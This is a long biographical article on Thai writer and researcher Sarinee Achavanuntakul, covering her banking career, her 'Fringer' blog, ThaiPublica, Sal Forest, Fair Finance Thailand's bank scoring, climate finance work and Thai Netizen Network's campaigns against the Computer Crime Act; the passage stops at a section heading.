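# Sarinee Achavanuntakul: her career in finance, writing, sustainable business and Thai digital rights

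## How did Sarinee Achavanuntakul move from banking to writing?

Sarinee Achavanuntakul (สฤณี อาชวานันทกุล) is a Thai writer, translator and researcher from Bangkok whose subjects are sustainable business, finance and digital rights. She trained as a financier and worked in banking for almost a decade before she left to write. Many Thai internet users first knew her as "Fringer", the name of her blog. She has since founded or co-founded several organisations, and her main dated roles are these:

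- December 2008: co-founder of the Thai Netizen Network (TNN), a digital rights group
- September 2011: co-founder of ThaiPublica, an online investigative news organisation
- 2012: member of a consumer protection sub-committee at Thailand's broadcasting regulator
- July 2013: co-founder of Sal Forest, a Bangkok company that researches and promotes sustainable business
- 2017: co-founder of Fair Finance Thailand, a coalition that assesses the sustainability policies of the country's largest banks
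- Early 2024: founder of Climate Finance Network Thailand (CFNT), which helps to mobilise climate finance

She has also taught. Net Impact, a network for people interested in responsible business, listed her as an adjunct professor in Thammasat University's commerce and accounting faculty when it invited members to hear her story in Bangkok.

### Almost a decade in banking

Sarinee holds a BA in economics from Harvard University and an MBA in finance from New York University's Stern School of Business, according to Unlocking Capital for Sustainability's *Sarinee Achavanuntakul*, a conference speaker's biography. The fullest list of her employers in finance is on her Thai-language Goodreads author page, *สฤณี อาชวานันทกุล*. She was an investment banker at Deutsche Bank in Hong Kong, a loan officer at Siam Commercial Bank, and an investment banker and deputy director of corporate strategy at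 SCB Securities, that bank's brokerage. Her last post was executive director of Hunter Advisory. The Goodreads page says she worked in finance for more than eight years, and Koktail Magazine's *Sarinee Achavanuntakul* says "almost a decade", but neither profile dates the individual jobs.

The only reason her Goodreads biography gives for her leaving banking is that she decided to write and do research full time. The change may have been more gradual. She was already blogging in 2005 and publishing books in 2006. In 2012 Prachatai, an independent Thai news outlet, still called her a freelance financial analyst. About a year later, Sarah Marshall's *ThaiPublica investigative journalism and cute data visualisations*, an article for the trade site Journalism.co.uk, introduced her as an investment banker who also blogged. Some of these descriptions may be imprecise, but they are consistent with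 her continuing to use her banking skills as a writer. Some of her best-documented work analyses other people's financial accounts.

### Fringer

The blog's Thai name is คนชายขอบ (*khon chai khop*), roughly "person on the margins", and "Fringer" is her English version of it. At first she posted in both languages. In December 2005 she announced that she would write less often in English than in Thai, and Global Voices' *Thailand bilingual posting* (2005), an item on an international site that follows blogs around the world, preserved her explanation. She found it almost impossible to write in two languages without "switching between two different 'modes of thoughts'". When she wrote in Thai it was hard not to think from a Thai or Eastern perspective, and when she wrote in English, from an American or Western one. (Global Voices took Fringer for a man, perhaps because the pen name offered no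 clue.)

As she described it, the trouble with blogging in two languages lay more in the thinking than in the labour of producing everything twice. She had to work out her own argument in each language, and by her account it did not come out the same both times. Translating books, which she later did for a living, is different because a translator starts with an argument that somebody else has already finished.

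Writing in Thai also brought her work to Thai readers and editors, and the blog led to a regular column at Open Online, a Thai web publication. She later wrote other columns, and then books. She was still posting on the blog in May 2026, when she wrote about a US congressional hearing on scam networks.

Meanwhile, the army overthrew the elected government of Thaksin Shinawatra in September 2006 and seized power again in May 2014. Amnesty International wrote in an article published by Prachatai that, after the second coup, the authorities brought criminal charges against activists, journalists and internet users to stop them criticising.

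### Columns, books and two publishing houses

By 2014 Sarinee was writing a column on sustainable investment for Krungthep Turakij, a Thai-language business daily, and another on green business for the environmental magazine *Green World*, according to a profile in the Bangkok Post. She had earlier written a monthly column for Prachachat Turakij, a twice-weekly business paper. Writing for Krungthep Turakij allowed her to reach beyond people who already cared about sustainability, since its readers included the managers and investors whose conduct she wanted to change.

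At the time of the same profile, Sarinee was reading *The Bankers' New Clothes*, in which the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig rebut banks' arguments against holding more capital of their own. She praised it as an easy guide to the illusions of many bankers and hoped to summarise it soon in a column. She told the paper that she read most English non-fiction on a Kindle, and read it "functionally", to find out quickly what a book contained. She preferred paper for fiction and Buddhist teaching because it seemed to draw her in more. *Koktail* describes her as someone who "builds bridges with words". In much of her work, she takes an argument she has found in English non-fiction, often about finance or business, and puts it into Thai for people who would otherwise not come across it.

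Her books cover a wider range of subjects than her columns. Those with the most ratings on Goodreads belong to a group called *The Last Subject (the University Didn't Teach)*, which began in 2008 and collects Thai translations of graduation speeches. Further titles in the group are dated 2009 and 2013. She also published *(Un)important People* in 2008 and *Fifty Cartloads of Learning* in 2009, whose Thai title plays on a word used for counting both carts and books. Her economics books include a pocket guide to inequality (2011), and her books about life online include *Troll Way* (2014), whose Thai title uses the local slang for an internet troll, and *Digital Future* (2015). She has also published a book on board games, a hobby of hers.

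Her books also cover sustainable business, the subject closest to her later work. When the *Bangkok Post* interviewed her, she had two books on the subject due within two months. *Roo Laew Plian* ("Know and Change") collected her columns from the website of the Green World Foundation, an environmental charity. The other was her translation of *The Truth About Green Business* by Gil Friend.

This also helps explain the number of books. In *Sarinee Achavanuntakul*, an undated biography on the publishing platform Issuu, she put the total at over 60 written and translated since 2006. She must have posted it after July 2013, because it mentions Sal Forest. If it dates from 2013 or 2014, she was producing about seven books a year, which would be hard to believe if they were all original works. Goodreads listed 82 distinct works under her name in 2026, but members help compile its listings, so that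 figure is best taken as rough. Neither count separates the books she wrote from those she translated.

She also moved into publishing, and *Koktail* credits her as a co-founder of two Thai houses, Open Worlds Publishing and Salt Publishing. The appeal for a translator is clear, since publishers decide which foreign books appear in Thai.

### ThaiPublica

Through her column in Prachachat Turakij, Sarinee also got to know the paper's executive editor, Boonlarp Poosuwan. Sarinee told Marshall that the two would "commiserate and complain" about the state of the Thai media and its falling advertising income. Around the same time, Sarinee began to read ProPublica, a non-profit American investigative news site funded by philanthropy. She proposed something similar for Thailand and told Boonlarp "you should just quit your job", and Boonlarp agreed.

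ThaiPublica went online in September 2011. Sarinee had the idea for the site and sat on its editorial board, but other people did most of the reporting. Poosuwan became executive director, and two more senior journalists joined from the same newspaper. Nearly two years later, the site had six journalists, including one who had covered the finance ministry for 15 years and another who had covered the Bank of Thailand, the central bank, for just as long. Sarinee claimed that ThaiPublica could usually break stories about those two institutions faster and with better data than its rivals. She also said it was among the first outlets to report in detail on the rice-pledging scheme, under which the government bought farmers' rice at well above the market price.

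She wanted "a new model" because good investigative reporting takes time, somebody has to pay the journalists while they do it, and advertisers tend to avoid controversy. ThaiPublica opened with seed money from sympathetic patrons, an approach close to the American example, but then had to earn its own income. Its traffic of 7,000 to 10,000 readers a day was too small for web advertising to support it. So the staff bundled the advertising with the ThaiPublica Forum, a public conference held every two or three months on a topic such as rice pledging. Sponsors liked that reporters from other outlets came to the forums and that the debates appeared on the evening news and in the next day's papers.

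The arrangement paid the salaries. Sarinee attributed the success in finding sponsors to the contacts of Poosuwan and her colleagues, who had spent years reporting on Thai business. But the arrangement also made an outlet that investigates economic affairs dependent on companies willing to sponsor it, which ProPublica's philanthropic funding is partly meant to avoid. Marshall's article contains no sign that a sponsor ever influenced a story, but it raises the general danger of conflict between advertisers and editors, and a forum sponsor is similar to an advertiser.

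Sarinee acknowledged a second weakness. The site was, in her words, "pretty much print media on the web", because most of its journalists came from newspapers and there was no money left to retrain them. The exceptions were three interactive graphics that the Thai design firm Opendream made with a grant from the Thai Health Foundation. One showed government spending as a cartoon and let readers decide how they would allocate the money. Another, not yet published when Marshall wrote, would use what Opendream's co-founder called "cute" figures to show how a new tax code would affect people. Sarinee thought ThaiPublica could either keep writing long reports for the minority who want them, or turn its staff into data journalists and involve the public in the reporting. She hoped for the second.

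### Reading the Crown Property Bureau's annual report

Sarinee's own contributions to the site differed from its newsroom's. One example is her July 2012 post about the Crown Property Bureau, which managed the wealth of the Thai monarchy. Yoshifumi Tamada, in *国王財産* ("The King's Property"), traces the Bureau to a 1948 reform, made after a coup in 1947 had begun to restore the palace's position. Government control loosened, and the Bureau came to manage a fortune in land and shares, above all in Siam Cement and Siam Commercial Bank, where Sarinee had worked. Prachatai has described the Bureau as one of Thailand's "most revered yet opaque" financial institutions. Writing about it is also delicate because insulting the monarchy can bring up to fifteen years in prison.

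According to Prachatai's summary of her post, Sarinee began with the financial highlights page of the Bureau's annual report for 2011. There the Bureau named rent, dividends from Siam Commercial Bank and dividends from Siam Cement as its three main sources of revenue. It reported 2,700 million baht in rent but gave no figure for the dividends. On the same page, it called itself financially sound because of the stable income from all three. Sarinee pointed out that the Bureau listed "accountability" among its core values, yet had disclosed the amount from only one of its main sources of income.

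She wrote that the only other official information was in *King Bhumibol Adulyadej: A Life's Work*, a book produced under the supervision of former prime minister Anand Panyarachun, which nobody had yet translated into Thai. According to the book, the Bureau held shares and property worth US$33 billion in 2005. Its land included about 8,400 rai in Bangkok (some 13 square kilometres) and 25,000 rai in the provinces (40 square kilometres), on which it had more than 40,000 rental contracts. The one published figure, 2,700 million baht, was roughly $90 million at the 2011 exchange rate, or about 0.3% of $33 billion.

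She also found that neither the book nor the annual report mentioned the Kempinski hotel chain, which the Bureau owned. This omission was arguably more telling than the missing income. A patient reader could have estimated that income, because Siam Cement and Siam Commercial Bank were listed companies that published their dividends and largest shareholders, but a reader who relied on the Bureau's report would not have known to look for the hotels.

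Sarinee contrasted the Bureau with Britain's Crown Estate, which submits an annual report to Parliament with exact figures for its sources of income and publishes it on its website. The comparison is fair as a standard of disclosure, but the Crown Estate hands its profits to the British Treasury, which gives Parliament an obvious claim to see the accounts, whereas Thai law left the Bureau's income to the king. Her stronger point, which needed no foreign example, was that the Bureau had fallen short of a value it had chosen for itself.

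She ended the post with the book's quotation from the Bureau's director-general, Chirayu Isarangkun Na Ayuthaya, on the public's growing interest in the institution. He said this interest made him think all the time about the right balance, and warned that "excessive curiosity can also lower a dignified and trusting relationship."

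## What does Sal Forest do, and what grew out of it?

Sarinee founded Sal Forest in July 2013 with Pattraporn Yamla-or, who also uses the surname Yerburgh. Pattraporn came from marketing. While working at Thammasat Business School, she had co-founded the Southeast Asian round of the Global Social Venture Competition, a contest for new businesses with a social purpose. Five researchers joined the two founders, according to the company's description of itself in *Sal Forest*, its entry in DevelopmentAid's directory of international development organisations.

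The founders called Sal Forest Thailand's first "sustainable business accelerator". It aimed to speed up public discussion of sustainable business through events, training, publications and research. The word "accelerator" is a little misleading, because such a programme usually picks a batch of start-ups, gives them money and mentoring for a few months, and often takes a share of each in return. Another version of the firm's description uses "planting" instead of accelerating, which is closer to what it does. ANDE, a network of organisations that support small businesses in developing countries, lists research, events, introductions to partners and help with measuring impact among Sal Forest's services, but not funding.

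Sal Forest is legally a limited company. Thailand created a formal register of social enterprises under a 2019 act, but the company's description does not mention registration, and DevelopmentAid classes the company as a consulting organisation.

### Research, impact and human rights

By October 2024 Sarinee had carried out more than 35 research projects since 2013, according to her speaker's biography at Unlocking Capital for Sustainability. They covered business and human rights, food supply chains, sustainable banking and the "just energy transition", a move away from fossil fuels that does not put the burden on workers and poor communities. She had also designed and taught workshops for more than 1,200 people from government, business and civil society. The biography credits this work to her, though she presumably did much of it with Sal Forest's staff.

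Some of the company's publications make a commercial case for sustainability. The Thai subtitle of Duanphen Limsritrakul's *Green Profits* (2016) means roughly "you can go green and still get rich". Sal Forest's two founders edited the book, which the company published with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. One source for the book's tables is a study comparing the costs of organic and conventional dairy farming. Costs are a sensible place to start with business readers, since a manager who accepts that organic farming is better for the land may still assume that it loses money.

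Pattraporn made a similar case to a corporate audience in *The way nature is* (2019), a promotional item from SCG, the industrial group once known as Siam Cement. She introduced the circular economy, in which businesses bring used materials back into production. Her appearance does not mean that SCG was a client.

Sal Forest also carries out social impact assessments, which examine what a project has changed for the people it affects. One version it offers, called social return on investment, expresses those changes in money. The assessor estimates the value of the benefits, subtracts whatever would have happened anyway, and divides the result by the cost. A training scheme that cost 1 million baht and produced additional benefits worth 3 million would have a ratio of three to one. The ratio's accuracy depends on estimates such as what a year of better health is worth, or how many trainees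 would have found work without the scheme.

Sal Forest's human rights work is based on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company should carry out "due diligence" by identifying the harm it may do to people, preventing or reducing that harm, and accounting for its response. A risk assessment covers the first part of this process. In April 2023 Sal Forest presented the Ministry of Justice's rights department and the United Nations Development Programme with *Human Rights Due Diligence Readiness of Thai Companies* (2023), a study of how prepared Thai businesses were for the whole process.

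Sarinee has carried out human rights risk assessments for several large Thai conglomerates. She also criticises large companies in public, and one of them, Gulf Energy, has sued her.

### How Fair Finance Thailand scores a bank

Sarinee's banking experience is most obviously useful in Fair Finance Thailand, where she has led the research team. Sal Forest formed this coalition with four non-profit groups: International Rivers, the Foundation for Consumers, the EnLaw Foundation and Ecological Alert and Recovery (EARTH), which works on industrial pollution. The coalition dates from 2017 according to Sarinee's biography, but from 2018, the year of its first assessment of Thai banks, according to a press release about the second assessment (Oxfam, 2020).

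Every year the coalition assesses how far each bank's published policies meet international standards on subjects such as climate change and human rights. Its scoring method comes from Fair Finance Guide, an international network of similar coalitions, which issued the first version in 2014 and has since updated it several times. The researchers read only what a bank has made public and compare it with a list of principles, called elements, grouped into themes.

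For each element, a bank gets 1 point if its policy commits it to the principle across all relevant parts of its business. It gets half a point if the policy contains the essentials of the principle but not all of it, and between half a point and 1 point if the policy covers only part of the business. The researchers turn the points in each theme into a percentage, and the bank's total is the average of those percentages.

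Some elements are easier to satisfy than others. Fair Finance Guide gives six examples from the human rights theme. Two concern the bank itself, which should respect human rights and tolerate no discrimination at work. The other four concern the companies it finances, which should respect human rights, make a policy commitment to do so, carry out due diligence and provide a remedy when they do harm. If these six made up the whole theme, a bank that fully met the first two, half met the third and had no policy on the rest would score 2.5 out of 6, or about 42%. Most of its points would come from promises about its own conduct, although a bank can do far more damage through the companies it finances.

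### The 2019 assessment

In the second round, the researchers used twelve themes to assess the policies that the nine largest commercial banks had disclosed by 31 December 2019. Every bank improved on its 2018 score, but the average was only 21.31 points out of 120, or just under 18%. TMB Bank came first with 22.6%, followed by Kasikornbank with 20.7% and Siam Commercial Bank, Sarinee's former employer, with 20.3%. Oxfam's press release names no funder.

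Oxfam gave the average scores for the three strongest and five weakest themes:

| Theme | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial inclusion | 49.3% | 54.4% |
| Consumer protection | 34.7% | 46.8% |
| Anti-corruption | 41.7% | 42.6% |
| Remuneration | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Gender equality | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Human rights | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Climate change | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Nature | 0% | 1.7% |

The average bank earned about two-thirds of its points from the three strongest themes, which are also the ones where banks have their own reasons to act. The coalition attributed the high score for financial inclusion partly to digital banking, which brings in customers and helps people who had no account, but it warned that customers who depend on branches might lose out. TMB was the only bank to score on nature. The average for that theme was 1.7% and the other eight banks scored zero, so TMB must have scored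 about 15%.

The most damaging finding was that six of the nine banks still had no clear public credit policy covering environmental and social risks. Every Thai bank had signed the Thai Bankers Association's guidelines on responsible lending four and a half months earlier, on 13 August 2019. The other three banks had the highest scores, but even they had few policies for particular industries.

Sarinee was still encouraged. The research team had shown the banks its draft results, and most of them had co-operated. Several "even disclosed more policies on their websites during the process", she said, and their final scores rose as a result. The campaign succeeded in getting banks to publish commitments that customers could hold them to. But the scores are harder to rely on as a measurement, because a bank could raise its score before publication without changing a single loan. TMB climbed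 from ninth to first in one year, and a bank can rewrite its policies in that time much more easily than it can replace its borrowers.

### The latest round

In February 2026, Fair Finance Thailand (2026) announced the results of its eighth assessment, which covers 2025. By then Itchaya Sengmee and Settanan Khansorn were presenting the findings for the research team. The coalition now assesses eleven banks, some of them state-owned special-purpose institutions, and it had just adopted stricter criteria. The average score rose from 28.36% to 28.84%, and eight banks improved.

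TMBThanachart Bank (ttb), formed when TMB merged with Thanachart Bank, came first for the seventh year running with 40.75%, followed by Siam Commercial Bank with 38.95% and Kasikornbank with 38.47%. Because a total is an average of theme scores, ttb earned about two-fifths of the available points, roughly what the imaginary bank above earned for human rights. The coalition's announcement gives only the totals, not the theme scores, but ttb's 1.8-point lead over Siam Commercial Bank is small. If the round had twelve themes, as in 2019, the lead would equal a gap of about 22 points in one theme, or a little over two full commitments in a theme with ten elements.

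Fair Finance Thailand took the results as evidence that Thai banks are "successfully evolving" alongside international standards. That is a generous reading of a rise of about half a point, although the tougher criteria probably hid some progress. The rise since 2019, when the average was just under 18%, is stronger evidence, especially since the coalition has added state institutions that lower the average. The best of them, the Government Savings Bank, scored 27.90%, below the average for all eleven. Changes to the criteria prevent an exact comparison with 2019, but the whole rise is hard to explain unless banks have put more of their policies in writing.

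### What a written policy cannot show

A score of this kind shows what a bank has promised publicly, but little about its loans. A bank may ignore a good policy when a profitable client comes along, and a bank with a poor score may turn down destructive projects under unpublished internal rules. Even the highest-scoring bank, at about 41%, has not made most of the listed commitments.

The coalitions try to fill the gap with case studies of particular loans and investments. According to Fair Finance Guide, these do not change a bank's policy score, but some national coalitions use them as a check. In Sweden's 2022 ranking, for instance, many banks had a warning sign next to their score because a case study had found them breaking their own commitments. This seems better than combining the two kinds of evidence into one number, since readers can see both what a bank has committed to and whether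 it was found breaking those commitments.

In a Thai case study, Fair Finance Thailand's *Time to Walk the Talk on "Responsible Lending"* traces who owned the Luang Prabang hydropower project, a dam on the Mekong in Laos, in October 2022. Two Thai companies from the same investor group, CK Power and CH Karnchang, held a combined 52%. That group had already built the Xayaburi dam, which it also operates. In November 2022 CK Power's shareholders approved raising its stake from 42% to 50%. A policy score would not capture any of these facts, but judging whether a loan is responsible requires knowing who is building the project and what they have built before.

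At a seminar held alongside the 2026 announcement, Penchom Saetang, EARTH's executive director, argued for a planned law that would create a public register of each polluter's toxic emissions. She said it would turn a bank's environmental checks "from a guessing game into a fact-based risk assessment". Kanongnij Sribuaiam, a law lecturer at Chulalongkorn University, wanted the Bank of Thailand to make such checks compulsory. Banks would learn more about their borrowers from the register, but outsiders could use it to judge a bank only if they also knew which polluters it had lent to.

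### Climate Finance Network Thailand

Fair Finance Thailand mostly presses banks to stop financing harm. In early 2024, Sarinee founded Climate Finance Network Thailand (CFNT), which she directs, to work on the related problem of getting money to projects that cut emissions or prepare the country for a hotter climate. Unlocking Capital for Sustainability's *Climate Finance Network Thailand (CFNT)* describes CFNT as a Bangkok think tank that works with banks, investors, regulators and campaigners to bring climate considerations into the Thai financial system.

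In July 2025 CFNT launched that year's Climate Finance Tracker, which follows how much money goes to climate projects. *Blended finance for climate action* (Arif, 2025), the Bangkok Post's coverage of the launch, reported that Thailand had spent 1.7 trillion baht on cutting emissions between 2018 and May 2025, about eleven and a half times the 148 billion it had spent on adapting to climate change. One likely reason is that a solar farm can repay a loan by selling electricity, whereas a flood wall earns no revenue from the people it protects.

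In February 2026, CFNT's report "Financing NDC 3.0", led by its head of research, Thanida Lawseriwanich, examined the climate plan that the Thai government had drawn up under the Paris Agreement. Thailand would need about 7 trillion baht (US$224 billion) to reach net zero emissions by 2050, and at least 700 billion baht a year from 2035, according to The Nation's *Thailand’s ‘Net Zero’ goals still distant* (2026). (The article's summary line mistakenly gives the 7 trillion as an annual figure.) The two figures are hard to reconcile, because 700 billion a year from 2035 to 2050 would total more than 10 trillion. By comparison, the recent total of 1.7 trillion baht in Arif's article averages about 230 billion a year, a third of the annual sum that CFNT wants.

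The report criticised the government's plan for listing technologies that could reduce emissions but few actual projects whose costs an investor could compare. The plan also included little on adaptation, and it relied on forests to absorb carbon although Thailand had lost forest continuously between 2015 and 2025.

CFNT recommended that the government reduce the risk to private investors through blended finance, in which public or charitable funders take on part of the risk so that commercial lenders will join in. It also called for speeding up the Climate Change Act and using new international funds. Its other main proposal was a government climate finance tracker. CFNT already publishes one, but a ministry, unlike a think tank, could require other public bodies to report their spending.

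CFNT released its next tracker in July 2026, at an event that reused the phrase "Time to Walk the Talk" from the Luang Prabang study. Thairath's *How Much Does a Heating Planet Affect Thailand?* (2026) reported on a CFNT seminar, subtitled "From 'Why' to 'How'", on how to finance emission cuts effectively. The newspaper presented climate action as a way to attract new investment and warned that the economy might grow more slowly without it.

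## What has she done for digital rights and open culture in Thailand?

Sarinee campaigned on digital rights years before she worked on banks or climate finance. She helped launch the Thai Netizen Network (TNN) on 2 December 2008, in a group of bloggers, free-speech activists, webmasters and owners of internet service providers.

The group grew out of informal meetings held earlier that year. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' article *Fighting back against Thai censorship*, it became a formal organisation soon after officials threatened to close several websites, including Prachatai, over posts they considered offensive to the monarchy. Supporters and opponents of Thaksin, the prime minister deposed in 2006, were then waging what Prachatai English called a cyber war. Each side used the laws on defamation and lèse-majesté (insulting the monarchy) against the other.

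People who only ran websites were also at risk. In May 2008 police arrested Siriporn Suwannapitaka, the owner of a web forum called 212Cafe, because one of its users had posted nude photographs of a woman out of spite. Siriporn had just come back from holiday. He told the Asia Media Forum, whose report Prachatai republished, that 212Cafe had 28,000 users, that the police could not direct him to the page, and that they had not tried to arrest the person who posted the photographs. He had to raise 100,000 baht for bail.

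### What the Computer Crime Act allowed

TNN's main target was the Computer Crime Act of 2007, passed by a legislature that the leaders of the 2006 coup had appointed. The Act covers hacking and sabotage, but it also covers speech, and TNN wanted to separate the two. Under Section 14 of the Government of Thailand's *Act on Computer Crime B.E. 2550* (2007), a person could go to prison for up to five years for putting any of these online:

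- false data likely to harm another person or the public
- false data likely to damage national security or cause panic
- data that amounted to a national security or terrorism offence under the Criminal Code
- obscene material that the public could see

Knowingly forwarding such material carried the same penalty. The Criminal Code classes insults to the monarchy as offences against national security, so a post that broke the lèse-majesté law could also break this one.

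Section 15 set the same penalty for a service provider who intentionally supported or consented to an offence. The meaning of "consented" mattered a great deal to someone like Siriporn, because a court might decide that a forum owner who left a post up had consented to it. The safest course was to delete anything doubtful. TNN complained that the section pushed webmasters into censoring their own sites.

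Investigators could demand records of a user's connections from a service provider on their own authority, but Section 19 required them to get a court's permission to copy data, break encryption or seize a computer. TNN's objection that Section 19 gave officers too much power therefore makes more sense as a complaint about police practice. Chiranuch Premchaiporn, who ran Prachatai, said that in many cases the police had taken servers and computers even without a proper court order.

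### From committee member to president

When TNN began, Supinya Klangnarong, a media reform campaigner, was its coordinator and Sarinee was on its committee. A few years later, under Yingluck Shinawatra's government, The Nation's *The right to speak out* described Arthit Suriyawongkul as the face of the group. TNN then had four staff and fewer than ten active members, and relied on funding from organisations in Germany, Britain and Canada.

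TNN registered as the Foundation for Internet and Civic Culture in May 2014, the month of the second coup. According to GISWatch's *Arthit Suriyawongkul*, Arthit co-founded the foundation and was TNN's coordinator. Sarinee was the foundation's president by February 2015. Newspapers in December 2016 called her TNN's "leader" and its "founder", which is a little imprecise because many people started the group and a small working group ran it.

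OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, lists TNN's five themes as access to information, freedom of opinion and expression, privacy, participatory internet governance, and rights over information resources. TNN has trained activists and journalists in digital security, taught human rights lawyers about cybercrime law, and published an annual report on internet freedom in Thailand. It also helps people in trouble with the law, and in early 2009 it was arranging a lawyer for Suwicha Thakor, an oil-rig engineer held without bail over posts about the monarchy.

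Sarinee's own statements from this period are fairly cautious. At the launch she said that TNN's members disagreed about censorship and would work from common ground "instead of taking extreme sides". They opposed online pornography and cyberbullying, accepted self-regulation, and stood for "freedom coupled with clear responsibility". This moderate position was practical for a group that included owners of internet companies. Even so, Arthit later suspected that many Thais took TNN's members for anti-monarchists and trusted the group less as a result.

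In January 2009 the new government of Abhisit Vejjajiva announced that it had blocked more than 2,300 websites for material against the monarchy. It was also setting up an 80-million-baht "war room" to monitor and censor the internet. TNN members met Abhisit on 13 January. In an interview that Prachatai republished, Sarinee said his reaction was more positive than she had expected, but she still predicted that censorship would get worse because the government would give in to "ultra-conservatives".

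Her case against blocking was mostly practical. People overseas could still read a blocked page, its author could repost it elsewhere within seconds, and blocking took officials' time away from catching fraudsters. She also argued that reading insults to the monarchy would not make loyal people disloyal, and might even make them more sympathetic to it. She offered no evidence for this, but it was a clever argument to use with royalists, who could hardly reply that the public's loyalty was weak.

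She opposed surveillance less strictly than some of her colleagues. Many internet cafés had to register their customers, and Sarinee thought this unjustified because anonymous accounts and connection records already gave the police enough to trace a suspect. Other TNN campaigners thought the records, which providers had to keep for ninety days, clearly violated privacy. She also wanted internet companies and cafés to defend their customers' rights, and criticised them for "very aggressive self-censorship". She would have accepted controls on internet use if Thailand had faced a very high risk from a global terrorist group, but she said it did not.

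### Creative Commons in Thailand

Some of the people around TNN also worked on copyright. Normally anyone who wants to copy or adapt a work has to ask its owner. With a Creative Commons licence, the owner gives everybody permission in advance, on certain conditions. All six core licences require users to credit the author, and some also forbid commercial use, forbid altered versions, or require altered versions to carry the same licence. A translation counts as an altered version, so a book under a licence that forbids them may be free to copy, but nobody can publish it in Thai without asking the owner.

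Creative Commons, an American non-profit, announced that versions of its licences adapted to Thai law would launch on 2 April 2009. They were the fifty-first set that it and its local partners had completed worldwide. Phichai Phuechmongkol of the Dharmniti Law Office led the adaptation with unpaid partners, and the Thai Health Promotion Foundation supported the project. Phichai shared the project's leadership with Sunit Shrestha of ChangeFusion, which invests in social ventures. The launch team hoped to persuade Thai publishers and other content owners to reconsider how they licensed their work.

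Sarinee was connected to the project through colleagues. An earlier notice, Creative Commons' *Thailand*, lists Arthit as one of the team's four members, and Sunit had criticised the Computer Crime Act when TNN launched. Sarinee was not on that team or among the announced speakers at the launch, so others deserve the credit for the Thai licences.

### The digital economy bills

In January 2015 the military government's cabinet approved ten bills in principle, with three more to follow, and presented them as a plan for the digital economy. The ten included bills to create a new ministry, regulate cybersecurity, protect personal data and amend the Computer Crime Act. TNN called the whole set national security bills in disguise and opened a petition against them, which had gathered almost 10,000 signatures by 26 January.

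According to the petition, which Prachatai published, at least five bills would let officials search, seize or intercept communications without a credible judicial check. Article 35 of the cybersecurity bill, for example, let officials access communications by post, telephone or computer with written authority from the secretary of the new cybersecurity body. Another bill weakened the independence of the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, and TNN feared this would return radio frequencies to the government and the army. The data protection bill had dropped three committee seats for consumer representatives and added two for national security. That committee would also share a secretariat with the cybersecurity committee, although the first was supposed to protect personal information and the second would want access to it.

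Surangkana Wayuparb, who headed the state agency for electronic transactions, admitted mistakes in the bills, particularly in Article 35, and blamed the rush to finish before the next election. Major General Pichet Kongsri, who sat on a working group for the bills, asked critics to interpret "national security" more widely, as a balance between society, politics, the economy and individuals. This was not reassuring, because a wider meaning would give officials more reasons to use their powers.

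Sarinee's documented part came on 3 February, when TNN and three other organisations took an open letter to the junta-appointed assembly. Prachatai reported that, as the foundation's president, she told the assembly's representatives that the bills would gravely affect people's rights, and that members should consider them carefully and hear the public first. The other signatories were a citizen media institute, the Green World Foundation and the Foundation for the Blind. Blind people had a direct interest because the regulator's fund paid for accessibility work, and the bills would have turned it into a source of loans for state agencies and companies.

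The campaign did not stop the main changes. The government got its new ministry, and by 2017 the regulator had lost much of its independence and the state had regained control of the broadcasting and telecommunications spectrum, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2017*. The cybersecurity and data protection bills did not become law until 2019. While they were still bills, The Nation's *Rights advocates worry cyber bills a major threat* reported that the drafters had changed both after criticism, but opponents still feared that officials could seize computers without a court order.

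### The 2016 changes to the Computer Crime Act

The bill to amend the Computer Crime Act reached its final vote in December 2016. By then many people had used Section 14 of the act to sue critics for defamation. Section 14 carried up to five years in prison, compared with two under the ordinary defamation law. At the bill's second reading, a week before the vote, the assembly agreed to remove the overlap between the two laws, as rights groups had asked.

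On 15 December, a new draft appeared on the assembly's agenda. It banned "distorted" as well as false data, wording that nobody had proposed at the assembly's public forum three weeks earlier. Sarinee pointed out that the law on that year's constitutional referendum had contained the same word, and that the junta had used it to silence critics of the draft constitution. The referendum law covered only statements about the constitution, whereas the new bill covered everything online. "It's not any law's job to dictate what's 'true', 'false' or 'distorted'," she told Prachatai. Her objection was strong. A court can at least compare a false statement with the facts, but a prosecutor might call a true statement distorted because of what its author emphasised or left out.

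TNN and Amnesty International submitted a petition with 300,000 signatures that day. According to The Nation's *Embattled Computer Crime Act set to pass*, Prime Minister Prayut Chan-o-cha said many of the signatories had been misled, and denied that the bill had anything to do with a "single gateway", a plan to route the country's internet traffic through one point. On 16 December the assembly passed the bill by 168 votes to none, with five abstentions.

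The new text is in the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society's *Computer-Related Crime Act B.E. 2550*, an English translation of the amended law. It differs from the 2007 version in several ways that mattered to TNN:

| Subject | 2007 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful false data | Up to five years in prison | Also covers "distorted" data; requires dishonesty or deception; excludes defamation; maximum of three years if the victim is one person |
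| Service providers | Same penalty as the offender if they intentionally support or consent to the offence | Same penalty, but none if they followed the ministry's rules on removing material |
| Blocking by court order | Material whose publication is an offence under the Act | Also material that is merely contrary to public order or good morals, if a committee approves |
| Connection records | Officials may extend storage to one year | Officials may extend storage to two years |

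The assembly therefore kept the word Sarinee had attacked, but it also excluded defamation and gave forum owners a way to avoid prosecution. The provision on good morals caused particular alarm because it covered material that broke no law. Officials still needed a court order. During the final debate, the assembly enlarged the committee from five members to nine, three of them from outside government. Arthit thought these three would make little difference because the government's members would outvote them.

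In Pattaya Mail's *Thai Netizen Network to monitor enforcement of computer crime law*, Sarinee said it was a pity the changes were so slight, but that they were "still better than no amendments at all". TNN would now watch how the police handled old cases and whether the committee was transparent. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand Cyber Crime Act Tightens Internet Control* (2016) was much harsher, and predicted that the junta would find it even easier to punish its critics. The two judgements are compatible, because the amendments helped people facing defamation claims but increased the risk to those who annoyed the government.

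Prosecutors still use the Act. In March 2026 an appeal court upheld the dismissal of charges against the politician Panthika Wanich, who had posted an old poem about the fate of Ayutthaya on Facebook, according to Thairath's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Charges Against Chorn Panthika Over Facebook Post* (2026). The case number dates from 2022, so the case had lasted about four years.

### Suing the army

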